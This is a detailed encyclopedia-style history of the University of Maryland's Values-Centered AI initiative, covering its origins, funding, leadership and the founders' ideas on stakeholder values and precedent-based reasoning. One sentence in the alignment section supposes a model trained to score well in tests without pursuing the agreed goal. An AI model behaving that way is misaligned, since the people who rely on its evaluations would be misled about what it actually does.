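# The founding of the University of Maryland's Values-Centered Artificial Intelligence initiative

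## Human-centered AI at Maryland before the initiative, 2020–2021

The Values-Centered Artificial Intelligence initiative (VCAI) is a program of research and teaching at the University of Maryland, College Park, on how to build AI around the norms and values of the people it affects. Hal Daumé III, a professor of computer science, led it with three colleagues from philosophy and information studies. On April 3, 2023, the university announced the initiative, along with the internal grant that paid for it, in a news story titled *Grand Challenges Grant Launches Values-Centered AI Initiative* (2023).

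Available documents suggest that the initiative was founded in 2023, though people sometimes date it to about 2021. Daumé (2023) lists it among his grants in *Curriculum Vitae*, with the dates 2023–2025. The team did not propose it to the university until 2022, and no known document from 2021 mentions it by name. VCAI's "About" page on the University of Maryland website gives no founding date.

By the end of 2021, Maryland already had most of the people and many of the ideas that would go into VCAI. Ben Shneiderman had developed an influential account of human-centered AI, and three faculty members had run a workshop on the subject. Daumé and a colleague had won federal funding for a project on content moderation. Five Maryland researchers had written a paper together, and four of them later joined VCAI. The collaboration can fairly be dated to 2021, though the initiative itself began later.

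### Control and automation together

Human-centered AI is a design approach that aims to extend people's abilities while keeping them in control of the AI. Its chief advocate at Maryland was Shneiderman, a computer scientist who became founding director of the university's Human-Computer Interaction Lab in 1983 and was an emeritus professor by 2020. Xu (2026) still cites Shneiderman's 2020 work when defining the field in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, the introductory chapter of a handbook on the subject.

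*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) challenged a model of automation that engineers had used since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation on a single scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it carries out a suggestion if the person approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. On a single scale like this, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman found the same trade-off in the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars, and admitted that he had repeated it in one of his own textbooks.

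Shneiderman replaced the line with a square. One axis runs from low to high automation and the other from low to high human control, so a designer can aim for the corner where both are high. Some uses belong in other corners. An airbag needs high automation and low human control because it has to fire before anyone could approve it, while learning the piano calls for low automation and high human control. Shneiderman also marked danger zones at the edges of the square. He cited the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of excessive automation, because its designers left an automatic flight-control system out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes, which can be prevented by guards such as an ignition lock that stops a drunk driver from starting a car.

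His most fully worked example is the delivery of pain medicine in a hospital, for which he compared four designs:

- A morphine drip gives a fixed amount at regular times. Automation and patient control are both low.
- A machine picks doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors. Automation is higher, but the patient has little say, and the sensors cannot detect how much pain the patient feels.
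- The patient squeezes a trigger to get a dose. Control is high and automation low. A lock blocks another dose for six to ten minutes and caps the total over one to four hours.
- The patient still squeezes the trigger, but sensors and machine learning set a suitable dose for that patient and disease. The device explains why there are limits, and a control center watches hundreds of such devices for failures.

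Shneiderman's goal was the fourth design, but it is unclear whether it gives patients as much control as the third. Within limits, the third design's simple trigger lets the patient control both when the drug arrives and how much, whereas software picks the dose in the fourth. Shneiderman placed both designs in the upper half of the square but had no way to measure the difference, and he listed objective measures of control and autonomy as future research. His claim that control and automation can rise together therefore rests on well-chosen examples, which show that the trade-off is not inevitable but not how often designers can avoid it.

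He also argued, more firmly than many of his colleagues, that computers are not teammates or collaborators, and that designers who think of them that way will miss what computers do best. Xu describes a continuing debate over whether AI should be a tool or a teammate, and takes a middle position in which an AI system may act as a collaborator so long as humans keep the leading role and the final authority.

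Shneiderman said less about whose values a system should serve. He mostly named the goals himself, among them self-efficacy, creativity and responsibility, and then asked how good design could serve them. In *Human Centered AI*, for a tutorial at the lab's symposium in May 2021, Shneiderman (2021) did mention values, describing the approach as "serving human needs, values, and goals". *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2021), from that January, also discussed widening AI's "technology-centered scope", and VCAI's founders later used the same adjective for the practice they opposed.

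In his essay *Human-Centered AI*, for *Issues in Science and Technology*, he counted more than 400 reports on responsible and fair AI. He argued that an instruction such as "mitigate social biases" is fine but not enough, because software engineers need specific guidelines, clear examples and criteria for knowing when they have done a good job. He recommended practices from engineering and management: testing the software and its data, keeping activity logs like an aircraft's flight recorder, and having company leaders commit to safety. A team could do all of this well and still have no procedure for deciding what counts as fair when the people affected disagree.

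### The workshop of May 2020

On May 28, 2020, Shneiderman ran a one-day online workshop with John Dickerson, an assistant professor of computer science, and Hernisa Kacorri, an assistant professor of information studies. The workshop was part of the Human-Computer Interaction Lab's annual symposium. The program, the University of Maryland's *Human-Centered AI* (2020), advertised case studies, guidelines and theories for combining the benefits of AI with appropriate human control.

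Dickerson spoke about markets in which price alone cannot match supply to demand, such as kidney exchange, school choice and refugee placement. An algorithm can make the matches, but it must decide whether to match people now or wait for a better match, and it must balance fairness and diversity against economic efficiency. Someone must first define the "best" match. Dickerson pointed out that stakeholders each bring their own value judgments, and he presented ways to combine those judgments and build them into the matching system. His subtitle was about dividing the labor between policymakers and technicians. Of the talks that day, this one came closest to what VCAI would later take up, because it treated the choice of values as a problem in its own right.

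Kacorri spoke about her research on machine teaching, in which people with no expertise in machine learning train a system themselves. She examined how such people understood the task of teaching a computer to classify images.

Alison Smith-Renner, who was finishing a doctorate at Maryland, examined how people experience control over a system. In two studies, she and her colleagues let people adjust topic models, which are programs that find themes in a collection of documents. Users disliked slow updates most, followed by models that failed to do what they had asked. Users disagreed about unexpected changes, which some welcomed when they turned up interesting information. These results complicate Shneiderman's vertical axis, because a person can have plenty of formal control over a system and still find it frustrating, and some people will happily give up a little predictability for something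 useful.

The speakers did not all share Shneiderman's view of machines, either. Brian Pierce, of the university's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security, described AI as turning machines from tools into partners, and asked what people should want from that partnership. Frank Pasquale, a professor at the university's law school in Baltimore, discussed the promise and dangers of writing formal criteria for machines to use in judging people.

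### The paper of December 2021

The three organizers next wrote a paper with Daumé and Joel Chan, of the College of Information Studies, for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop took place online on December 13, 2021. Its program, NeurIPS's *Human Centered AI* (2021), lists the paper as "Supporting human flourishing by ensuring human involvement in AI systems", while Daumé's CV ends the title with "AI-infused systems". Neither entry includes an abstract, so the title is the only evidence of the paper's argument. NeurIPS's *Ethics* (2021) also lists the paper in the workshop's panel on ethics.

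The title does shift the emphasis by making human involvement the means and human flourishing the end, whereas Shneiderman's 2020 paper had promised above all a dramatic increase in human performance. "Involvement" is also a looser word than "control". A patient holding a trigger has control, while a community can be involved in a system by helping decide what it should do, without operating it. The authors may not have intended that distinction. On his own page of related work, Shneiderman (2022), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, listed an April 2022 National Academy of Engineering piece titled "Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems", which is nearly the same phrase with "control" instead of "involvement".

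The workshop's organizers had explicitly invited papers on values. In their call, they described values and ethics as bound up with "localized, situated, and culturally-informed human perspectives" and asked for useful ways to compare them. Researchers from Cornell and Microsoft contributed a paper on stakeholder participation, and in its title they warned against an approach they called "Add Diverse Stakeholders and Stir". The Maryland group was thus joining a discussion that had already begun elsewhere.

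Four of the paper's five authors later joined VCAI. The University of Maryland's *Grand Challenges* page lists Daumé as the initiative's principal investigator and Chan, Dickerson and Kacorri as team members, but does not list Shneiderman. It also lists Marine Carpuat, who had presented a second Maryland paper with Ge Gao at the same NeurIPS workshop, on machine translation for teams whose members speak different languages.

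### Daumé and Learning Code(s)

Daumé came to these questions from natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. He earned his doctorate at the University of Southern California in 2006 with a thesis in the field, spent four years at the University of Utah, and moved to Maryland in 2010. Much of his earlier research was technical, on subjects such as machine translation and getting a model trained on one kind of text to work on another.

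In June 2017 Daumé took an additional post at Microsoft Research in New York, and from 2018 fairness became a second line of work alongside his technical papers. Part of it was about the people who build AI systems. "Datasheets for Datasets" (2018), written with Timnit Gebru and others, is about documenting the data that developers use to train AI. A 2019 paper with Kenneth Holstein and several Microsoft colleagues examined what industry practitioners need to make their systems fairer. In 2020 he and three co-authors published a critical survey of work on "bias" in language processing research.

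In March 2021 Daumé moderated a panel at a campus screening of *Coded Bias*, a documentary on discrimination by algorithms, and that fall he taught a course called "Just Machine Learning" to 25 students. His later statements have something in common with Shneiderman's outlook, and he may already have held similar views by then. A Schmidt Sciences profile, *Hal Daumé III*, describes the aim of his research as language systems that interact naturally with people and promote their self-efficacy while reducing harm to society. "Self-efficacy", a person's confidence in their ability to get things done, is one of Shneiderman's favorite terms. In an interview after 2023, published by the University of Maryland, Daumé said that if he could change one thing, he would get people to stop worrying about "autonomous AI systems".

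The federal grant began in the same fall as the course. The National Science Foundation gave $780,000 over three years to "Learning Code(s)", a project on content moderation, the work of enforcing an online community's rules about what people may post. Katie Shilton, of the College of Information Studies, was the principal investigator, and Daumé and the computer scientist Michelle Mazurek were co-principal investigators.

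The researchers started from a problem described on the University of Maryland's *DASS* project page. Moderators bear a heavy burden because they repeatedly see toxic material. Software that recognizes such material could spare them some of it, but determined posters can evade detection with subtle and coded language. In *Community-Centered Design of Automated Content Moderation*, Gilbert, Shilton and colleagues proposed a machine learning tool that supports moderators' decisions but leaves those decisions to them. In Shneiderman's terms, the tool was meant to combine high automation with high human control.

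The team based the tool on value sensitive design, which added something his framework lacked. In this approach, designers find out what matters to the people a system will affect and let the findings shape the technology from the start. This suits moderation because a remark that breaks one community's rules may be ordinary talk in another. A filter built without the community's input has to rely on the developer's idea of what is offensive.

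The team hoped for better working conditions for moderators, stronger enforcement of communities' own policies, and readiness for future federal legislation. Published results are hard to link to the grant. In 2023 Daumé and four co-authors published a study of how explanations of anti-Asian hate speech affect content moderators unequally, but his CV does not connect it with Learning Code(s). The project was due to run until September 2024, so Shilton and Daumé were still working on it when VCAI began with both of them among its four leaders.

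## How the university chose and funded the initiative, 2022–2023

On April 21, 2022, Maryland's provost, Jennifer King Rice, and its vice president for research, Gregory Ball, announced in a campus letter that faculty could compete for up to $30 million in internal funding for work on major social problems (University of Maryland Office of the Provost, *Grand Challenges Grants Program*, 2022). Project Grants would pay for research, and Institutional Grants would pay for new campus organizations, such as an institute, a major center or a school. Daumé and ten colleagues applied for an Institutional Grant and were among the final nine, but did not place in the top three. VCAI began with a smaller award that the university added partway through the competition.

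### What the university asked for

Administrators explained the terms five days later, at the University of Maryland's *Information Session* (2022). They planned to award up to three Institutional Grants, each worth up to $500,000 a year for three years. Participating colleges or departments had to match that dollar for dollar, in cash or in kind, so a full award came to $3 million. This was one-time money, according to the University of Maryland Division of Research's *Request for Proposals*, though the best performers might later receive funding from the university's regular budget.

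Applicants had until July 1 to send a three-to-five-page letter of intent. They had to say whom the new body would help and how, whether it would duplicate something the university already had, what it would achieve in its first three years, and how it could "ultimately improve the lives of millions of people". The university wanted partners on and off campus, new opportunities for students, and a plan for continuing after the grant ran out. It discouraged proposals from a single college.

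A team also needed funding commitments before anyone judged its idea. When the team submitted its letter of intent, the dean and department chair of its principal investigator (PI), the researcher who leads and is responsible for a project, had to commit funds in writing.

The organizers had Daumé's subject in mind from the start. Their examples of grand challenges included "Ethical, Fair & Trustworthy Technology", under which they listed bias-free AI, privacy and the transparent use of data.

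### From 24 proposals to nine

Twenty-four teams applied, with 210 faculty members among them. Rice and Ball reported these figures on July 18 in the University of Maryland Division of Research's *Grand Challenges Grants Update* (2022) and mentioned "ethics and human-centered artificial intelligence" as one of the topics. Peer review took the rest of the summer.

On September 27, Rice and Ball named nine finalists in a second letter, also titled *Grand Challenges Grants Update* (2022), from the University of Maryland Division of Research. Reviewers had considered the challenge each team chose, its potential effect on society, whether the work could grow, whether the results could be measured, and how well the team worked across disciplines and with outside partners. Rice and Ball did not explain individual choices, so it is unclear which criterion helped the AI proposal most. The other eight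 finalists covered literacy, digital accessibility, cities, climate, pandemics, food and water, microbes, and democracy. Two members of Daumé's team, Hernisa Kacorri and Huaishu Peng, were also on the accessibility team.

The finalists next had to attend a workshop to refine their ideas and then give a 20-minute presentation to university leaders. The university's president, Darryll Pines, attended the presentations in early November. Rice said in Carroll (2022), *‘Meaningful, Tangible, Real-world Impact’*, a December 6 interview for the university's news site, that the leaders had asked every team what would be different in ten years if its project succeeded. Some administrators attended partly because they could help find further money from government agencies, foundations and donors.

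Under the original rules, six of the nine finalists would have received no funding. Rice told Maryland Today that the university did not want to lose their ideas and had created a new category, the Grand Challenge Impact Award, for the six that missed an Institutional Grant. Daumé's team had therefore in effect secured funding in September, when reviewers cut the field from 24 to nine, and the later rounds determined only the amount.

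Rice also said in the interview that she and Pines had expected proposals on climate change and pandemics, but that "there were other compelling topics that we didn't expect". One of her two examples was literacy and equity, and the other was "values-centered artificial intelligence". The remark is a little odd, because the university's own call had suggested bias-free AI and her July letter had mentioned human-centered AI. She may have meant that she had not expected anyone to propose a whole institute for it. Or she may just have been praising the range of ideas, since she had been asked what impressed her most.

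The university announced the results on February 16, 2023, and the student newspaper, The Diamondback, covered them that day. Fifty projects won funding. VCAI received one of the six Impact Awards. The three Institutional Grants went to projects on climate change, on food, energy and water, and on literacy. The remaining grants went to 16 team projects and 25 individual ones.

### A new name and a larger team

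In September the proposal was called the "Human-Centered AI Institute". The earliest known use of "values-centered" for it is in Rice's interview on December 6, so the name changed during the ten weeks that also included the workshop and the presentation. In February, Maryland Today's *$30M in Grand Challenges Grants Awarded* still described the project as "human-centered artificial intelligence". The launch story of April 3 used the new name throughout, but the ambition it described was still to make Maryland a leader in human-centered AI.

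The founders do not seem to have explained the change publicly, and VCAI's *About* page gives no reason for it. Two explanations are plausible, but both are inferences.

The new name may have reflected the arrival of philosophers. The September list had none, and the April 2023 list had three: John Horty, Fabrizio Cariani and Eric Pacuit. Horty, who applies formal logic to legal and moral reasoning, became one of the four leaders. Weiss (2024), in *John Horty Named Distinguished University Professor*, described the aim of his field, "machine ethics" or "humane AI", as building a conceptual and technical framework for AI that is ethical and promotes human well-being. The launch story described VCAI's goal in almost the same words, which suggests that Horty helped shape how the team presented itself. However, Weiss wrote more than a year after the launch and could have borrowed VCAI's wording.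 It is also unclear whether the philosophers had joined by the time the name changed.

The other explanation is that the team wanted to distinguish its work from that of Shneiderman and the Human-Computer Interaction Lab, which was already known at Maryland as "human-centered AI." The team had to show that it was not duplicating existing work, so it had good reason to choose a different term.

The team doubled over the same period, from 11 faculty members to 22. All 11 from September stayed.

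| Field | September 2022 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 4 | 7 |
| Information studies | 4 | 7 |
| Philosophy | 0 | 3 |
| Business | 1 | 2 |
| Education | 1 | 1 |
| Hearing and speech sciences | 1 | 1 |
| Aerospace engineering | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 22 |

Some of that growth may reflect how the university compiled the lists. For the accessibility and microbiome proposals, the September letter listed both co-PIs, who share leadership of a project, and ordinary team members. For the AI proposal it listed only Daumé and ten co-PIs, so others, including philosophers, could already have been involved. A funding deadline may also have kept the philosophers off the first list. According to a University of Maryland notice, applicants from the College of Arts and Humanities, which includes philosophy, had to ask the college for matching funds by June 1, a month before the letters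 of intent were due. There is no evidence that Horty or his colleagues missed that deadline.

The leadership changed more than the membership. Of September's ten co-PIs, only Katie Shilton, who was already running the content moderation project with Daumé, still had that role in April. The other nine became team members. Shilton's new co-PIs were Horty and Vanessa Frías-Martínez, an associate professor of information studies who works on involving communities in technology design. Neither had been on the September list. John Dickerson, who co-wrote the 2021 workshop paper, also joined the team.

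### How much money VCAI received

University staff and Daumé gave four different figures for the award within about a year:

- In December 2022, Rice promised each Impact Award team up to $200,000 a year for two years, with "some additional matching from colleges". Without the match, that is at most $400,000.
- In its February 2023 press release, the University of Maryland put the limit at $500,000 over two years.
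- In April 2023, Maria Herd, who wrote the University of Maryland's launch story, reported $700,000 in "seed funding" from the Grand Challenges program.
- In the CV he updated that December, Daumé listed the grant at $1 million over two years.

The first two figures probably describe the same award. The University of Maryland Division of Research's *Grand Challenges Impact Awards* page gives a limit of $250,000 a year for two years, including the colleges' match. That totals $500,000, the figure in the press release. Rice's figure would also fit if the university paid $200,000 a year and the colleges added $50,000, but no official account gives that split.

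The other two are harder to explain. Herd's figure is $200,000 above the limit, and Daumé's is exactly double it. The Division of Research treats the colleges' match as part of the $500,000, so adding a full match to reach $1 million would count it twice, even though the university required a full match for its other three kinds of grant. Colleges or departments might have contributed more than they had to, and Herd and Daumé might have counted different contributions, but we can't check this without a published budget. Daumé's entry also contains at least one mistake, placing Frías-Martínez at George Washington University when she worked at Maryland.

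The best-supported figure is therefore the official limit of $500,000 over two years, and the actual total may have been higher. The university later let Impact Award teams apply for up to $100,000 more for a third year, but that came too late to explain the figures from 2023.

Whichever figure is correct, VCAI received much less money than the body its founders had proposed would have. According to figures in the University of Maryland Division of Research's *Grand Challenges 1.0*, an Institutional Grant paid four times as much per year as an Impact Award. Over its full term, an Institutional Grant paid six times the official limit for VCAI and three times the amount listed on Daumé's CV.

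Even the team projects, which did not have to create anything permanent, could receive up to $1.5 million over three years. The University of Maryland College of Information's *Units Across UMD Partner on Multidisciplinary Initiatives for AI Ethics, Accessible Technology* (December 2023) misleadingly counted VCAI among three "top-tier (highest funded)" projects, although only one of the three, the literacy project, had won an Institutional Grant.

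### Leadership, label and support

The University of Maryland grant page and Daumé's CV list him as principal investigator, and Herd called him "lead principal investigator". But the *Project Leads* page on VCAI's own website lists all four leaders alphabetically, without identifying one as head.

Daumé led VCAI, as the University of Maryland College of Education's *Artificial Intelligence, Human Values* says, but none of these documents calls him its director, and the initiative does not appear to have had one. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Katie Shilton* profile calls Shilton a co-PI of the initiative. Daumé's Schmidt Sciences profile describes him as director of two later Maryland institutes and does not mention VCAI.

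The university was inconsistent about what to call the project Daumé was leading. The proposal had been for an "institute", and the launch story had "initiative" in its headline and "center" in its text. The official grant page and a University of Maryland engineering page describe the project in mostly the same wording, but the grant page has "initiative" where the engineering page has "center". By December 2023 the College of Information was using "Initiative for Values-Centered Artificial Intelligence", and Daumé's CV has "Initiative on Values-Centered AI".

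"Initiative" is probably the best description. Institutional Grants were for new institutional structures, while the Division of Research describes Impact Awards as supporting collaborations across disciplines. A two-year collaboration among people who kept their posts in their own departments falls short of being an institute. The founders may have chosen the more modest word for that reason, though they have not said so.

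VCAI relied on the College of Information Studies, the philosophy department and the University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS), a research institute where all four leaders had appointments, for technical and administrative support. Herd, who worked in UMIACS's communications group, did not specify how much staff time, equipment or money each one gave.

The College of Information Studies and the philosophy department together supplied ten of the 22 faculty members. The University of Maryland published Herd's story on April 7, and the college's version adds a line about the role its two co-PIs would play in building the center. The grant page lists two outside partners, the Army Research Laboratory and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but does not describe what either agreed to do.

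## What the founders meant by values-centered AI

On the initiative's "About" page, VCAI's founders blamed AI's best-known failures on a neglect of human values. They wanted the people an AI system affects to help work out what those values require of it. The page is brief, and several steps of the argument lack support. John Horty, the philosopher among VCAI's four leaders, has spent years researching one step, which is applying a broad principle to a particular case.

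### From AI's failures to a role for stakeholders

The founders began with the familiar failures of sexism in hiring algorithms, racism in computer vision and criminal justice, and antisemitism and misogyny in chatbots. They added two they considered more subtle. Police arrested someone over a social media post that software had mistranslated, and Instagram's ranking of posts encouraged users, especially women, to show more skin to get an audience. The founders wrote that such cases "have largely been failures of the values" they wanted AI to respect.

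The Instagram case fits that description well, because the ranking software may have done just what its designers wanted. The mistranslation fits less well, because it was an ordinary technical error that better software might fix. Values become relevant when police act on a machine's translation without asking anyone who reads the language. The founders could fairly reply that no test of translation quality would show how police would use the output.

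The founders blamed these failures on a "technology-centered approach", which they traced to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on a chess program in the 1960s, although Newell and Simon had published one by 1958. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a programmer can study it in isolation. Schools and hospitals are different, and the founders argued that developers must build technology for them within the social setting where people will use it. They exaggerated when they claimed that AI practice had changed little since the chess program, because by 2023 researchers, including Daumé, had been studying fairness in AI for years.

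The founders then turned to the many lists of principles for AI, and thought it good news that these tend to agree on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena's survey of 84 documents, *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), names the same five values in the same order, and the founders probably took their list from it. The survey also supports the next step in their argument, because it found that the documents differed widely on what the principles meant, whom they applied to and how to carry them out, so some of the agreement was only about words.

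Principles can also conflict. The founders gave the example that nobody can have complete privacy if auditors check a system for discrimination. Technical methods can reduce this conflict, for instance by letting an auditor calculate hiring rates without reading anyone's file, but someone still has to collect data on race or sex.

The founders' main complaint was that the interpretation of values was left to developers and companies "disconnected from the communities impacted by AI tools". They wanted stakeholders to take part in "guiding" how developers interpret values, through new mechanisms that the founders planned to invent with particular communities. They did not describe any such mechanism, and "guiding" developers would not necessarily let stakeholders make the decisions.

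### Aims and research areas

The University of Maryland's *Values-Centered Artificial Intelligence (VCAI) Initiative* page, which the College of Information hosts, gives four aims. VCAI would develop theories, practices and tools for AI that:

- is open enough about how it works for people to understand and trust it;
- treats people fairly;
- helps people create and invent;
- protects stakeholders' privacy and keeps them secure.

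Most of these aims overlap with the five common principles, but creativity does not and is closer to Shneiderman's human-centered AI. None of the aims is specifically about responsibility, which is surprising because the program objected to how companies were making these decisions.

The founders also described the AI they hoped to see in 30 years. It would personalize medicine, with feedback from doctors and patients, and tailor lessons that teachers and students could criticize. It would also plan accessible routes, with engineers and transit riders involved, and help people communicate across languages. The people affected would have some say in how each system worked.

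The grant page on the University of Maryland website divides the work into three areas. AI researchers would build new technology that responds to human concerns. Philosophers would develop formal tools for representing values and reasoning about them. Specialists in human-computer interaction would adapt AI systems to people. Daumé explained this mix to Federal News Network by saying that computer scientists do not traditionally study what human values are, while humanists and social scientists do, so everyone should take part as an equal. According to the University of Maryland launch story, VCAI also needed experts in the fields where people would use the technology, and the team planned to begin with education and transportation.

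The grant page describes the method as a combination of "top-down ethical considerations and bottom-up community insights" but defines neither. Presumably, top-down work starts from general principles and applies them to a case, while bottom-up work starts from what people in a particular place know and want. For a route planner, a principle might be that disabled riders deserve equal service. Wheelchair users might then report that the elevator on an "accessible" route is usually broken. The principle protects them even if most riders would prefer a faster service that skips their stop, and the engineers learn from their report what equal service would take.

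Researchers in machine ethics, who try to design machines that act ethically, use "top-down" and "bottom-up" differently. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) explains that a top-down system follows moral rules that programmers have written by hand. People can understand its decisions, but the programmers have to foresee every complication. A bottom-up system learns from examples, which spares programmers that work but makes it hard to tell what the system has learned. For VCAI, "bottom-up" was about whose values count, but a company could train a bottom-up system in the machine-ethics sense without speaking to the people it affects.

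### How a precedent can settle a broad rule

The founders said that applying AI principles is like the work of courts, an analogy they credited to Horty. Legislators write "open-textured" rules, whose general wording does not settle every case, and courts decide what the rules require. *The Dynamics of Open Texture* (Kendrick, 2023) uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) records an example closer to AI, which Louise Dennis of the University of Manchester gave at an April 2023 seminar. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should be considerate to other road users, and anyone programming a self-driving car to follow the code would have to decide what that means.

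Horty's account of how courts fill such gaps is called the reason model of precedent. He published a first version in 2011, building on a proposal by Grant Lamond, and the *Introduction* to his 2025 book on the subject explains the main idea. When a court decides a case, it treats some reasons as more important than others. Later courts must decide cases consistently with that ranking, but they do not have to follow the earlier court's rule word for word.

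An invented example of the conflict between privacy and auditing can illustrate the model. An employer uses software to screen job applicants, and an outside auditor asks for the applicants' records to check for discrimination. Reason A, in favor of disclosure, is that the auditor cannot do the check without the records. Reason B, against it, is that the applicants never agreed to share them. A review panel orders disclosure because of A, and so ranks A above B, written as {B} < {A}.

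Two later cases show how far that decision reaches, under the definitions that Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022), sets out:

- A second employer's case involves only A and B. A refusal would have to rest on B, which would rank B above A and contradict the first panel. The second panel must order disclosure.
- A third employer's records also contain medical details, which is a further reason, C, against disclosure. Nobody has yet ranked A against B and C together, so the panel may refuse because of B and C, giving {A} < {B, C}. It may also order disclosure because of A. It may not refuse and give B as its only reason.

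Whichever way the third panel decides, its decision adds to the ranking, and the next panel to face exactly A, B and C must decide the same way. The rule gets more precise case by case, and nobody has to foresee every complication at the start.

The reasons a panel gives matter as much as its decision. Suppose a rejected applicant had also complained in the first case, giving the panel another reason to order disclosure, but the panel had relied on A alone. The second panel would still have to order disclosure, even though nobody had complained in its case. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes a weaker standard, under which a precedent settles a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won the earlier one. Under that standard, the second panel could refuse disclosure because its case lacked a complaint. A company that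 recorded its decisions but not its reasons would therefore give later reviewers much less guidance.

The first panel cannot learn from the model whether A should outweigh B. If that panel chooses badly, later panels must keep its choice unless one of them has the authority to overrule it.

There is no sign that VCAI built the model into an AI system. The closest known link is Ilaria Canavotto, now an assistant professor of philosophy at Maryland. She writes on her website that VCAI and the philosophy department supported her earlier postdoctoral position there. At the April 2023 seminar, a week after VCAI's launch, she presented work with Horty and Eric Pacuit, another VCAI philosopher, on using precedent in machine ethics, with a robot childminder as a possible application.

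### When communities disagree

Vanessa Frías-Martínez said at the launch that researchers would have to "listen and co-create with the communities" where people would use AI. The team planned to collect data that accurately represented communities and their shared values. The founders did not explain who would decide when people's values differed, for example if some job applicants wanted their records kept private and others wanted an audit.

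Horty argues that precedent is one sensible way to combine individual values into a shared ranking. Each decision-maker settles its own case and respects what others have already settled, so the group never has to agree on a complete theory of privacy or fairness. But the ranking depends heavily on the order of cases. If the first panel had cared most about privacy, it could have ranked B above A, and every later panel would have started from that ranking.

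In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (2023), Canavotto and Horty argue that ideas from the study of AI and law should be useful in AI ethics, but acknowledge that precedents have little force unless the decision-makers broadly agree on which factors matter. Their example, which recurs in Horty's work, is a household in which two parents, Jack and Jo, agree to treat each other's rulings about their children, such as who gets ice cream, as precedents. Jack and Jo agree that tidying a bedroom counts in a child's favor, but an employer and a civil rights group might not agree that a lack of consent counts against an audit. The children also have no say in the rulings, and a company could set up a review panel that likewise gives no say to the people affected.

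Canavotto considered what happens when precedents contradict each other, as they often do in real legal systems. The original model assumed that past decisions were consistent, and dropping that assumption alone would have made every new decision impermissible. Following a suggestion of Horty's, Canavotto instead required courts to add no new contradictions, and proved that they would then always have at least one permissible decision and never face contradictory duties. This lets courts keep deciding cases but does not settle the original dispute. If one community's panel has ranked A above B and another's has ranked B above A, a new case with only A and B may be decided either way.

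*The Jiminy Advisor*, a paper on machines that must answer to several stakeholders, takes another approach and rejects majority rule for moral questions. Its proposed system first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments already resolve the dilemma, then looks for a resolution in their combined rules. If both steps fail, further rules determine which stakeholders take priority in that situation. People have to write those priority rules too. Logic can help people apply a ranking consistently, but VCAI would also have needed a fair way to choose the decision-makers and hear appeals, and its founders published no plan for either.

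### Other efforts of the time

The founders mentioned only one of the better-known efforts in the field, that of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which they named as one of many bodies that had proposed principles. They were probably thinking of its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (October 2022). They published no comparison with the federal risk framework or with the centers at Stanford and Berkeley.

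The blueprint named five protections: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to the automated system. None was legally binding. The founders complained that AI development lacked ways to turn principles into practice, but this is only partly fair to the White House, which published a long guide to doing so along with the principles. It also advised developers to consult affected communities, though developers would still have decided what to do with the communities' advice.

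The same is true of the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of VCAI's listed partners, published in January 2023. This voluntary guide helps organizations govern, map, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. It recognizes that goals such as privacy and fairness can conflict and that the right balance depends on the setting, but it leaves each organization to find that balance. VCAI's founders wanted to change that arrangement.

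Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which opened in 2019, has a wider scope, in which values are one concern among several. A copy of Wikipedia's article *Human-centered AI* describes its research on intelligence itself, on extending human abilities, and on AI's effects on society, as well as its work to inform policy.

Values-centered AI, as the founders described it, gives more weight than Maryland's own human-centered AI does to people who are affected by a system but do not operate it. Shneiderman has argued since his public debates with Pattie Maes of MIT in 1997 that software should give its users a high level of understanding and control. In the hiring case, the user is the employer, who could understand the screening software perfectly and control every setting while the applicants had no say. Values-centered AI is still best seen as a branch of human-centered AI, the term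 the team used for the field at the initiative's launch.

### Respecting values and technical alignment

Technical alignment is research on getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it. It is the main concern of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016. In one of the center's best-known models, a robot and a person work toward a goal that only the person knows at first, and the robot must learn it from the person's actions.

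That model has one person in it, whose goal is by assumption the right one to serve. VCAI's founders were concerned with many people, some of whom never use the system and may object to its purpose. Screening software that did exactly what an employer intended would be aligned with the employer but could still treat applicants unfairly. Conversely, applicants, employers and auditors could agree on a fair goal, and engineers could then train a model that scored well in tests without pursuing it. Involving stakeholders would not prevent that failure, so a values-centered project needs technical alignment as well.

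In a University of Maryland interview, Daumé said people should stop worrying about "autonomous AI systems" and think more about systems that help people, an approach he called augmented intelligence.

The two fields have since moved closer together. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) argues that alignment research must deal with values that differ between people and change over time. It recommends using systems of several AI agents to reason about conflicts between these values.

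### Was the approach new?

The grant page calls VCAI's approach "novel in the world". The team was more modest on the initiative's home page, *Welcome to VCAI!*, where it said it would work with local stakeholders and "hopefully" transform how people practice AI globally.

The strongest evidence against the claim is value sensitive design, which already contains most of VCAI's argument. Batya Friedman and her colleagues have developed the method since the 1990s, mainly at the University of Washington, and Daumé and Katie Shilton were already using it in Learning Code(s), their content moderation project. Designers find out what matters to people and examine how technical choices help or harm those values. They also consider indirect stakeholders, who never use the system themselves, such as patients whose records hospital staff look up.

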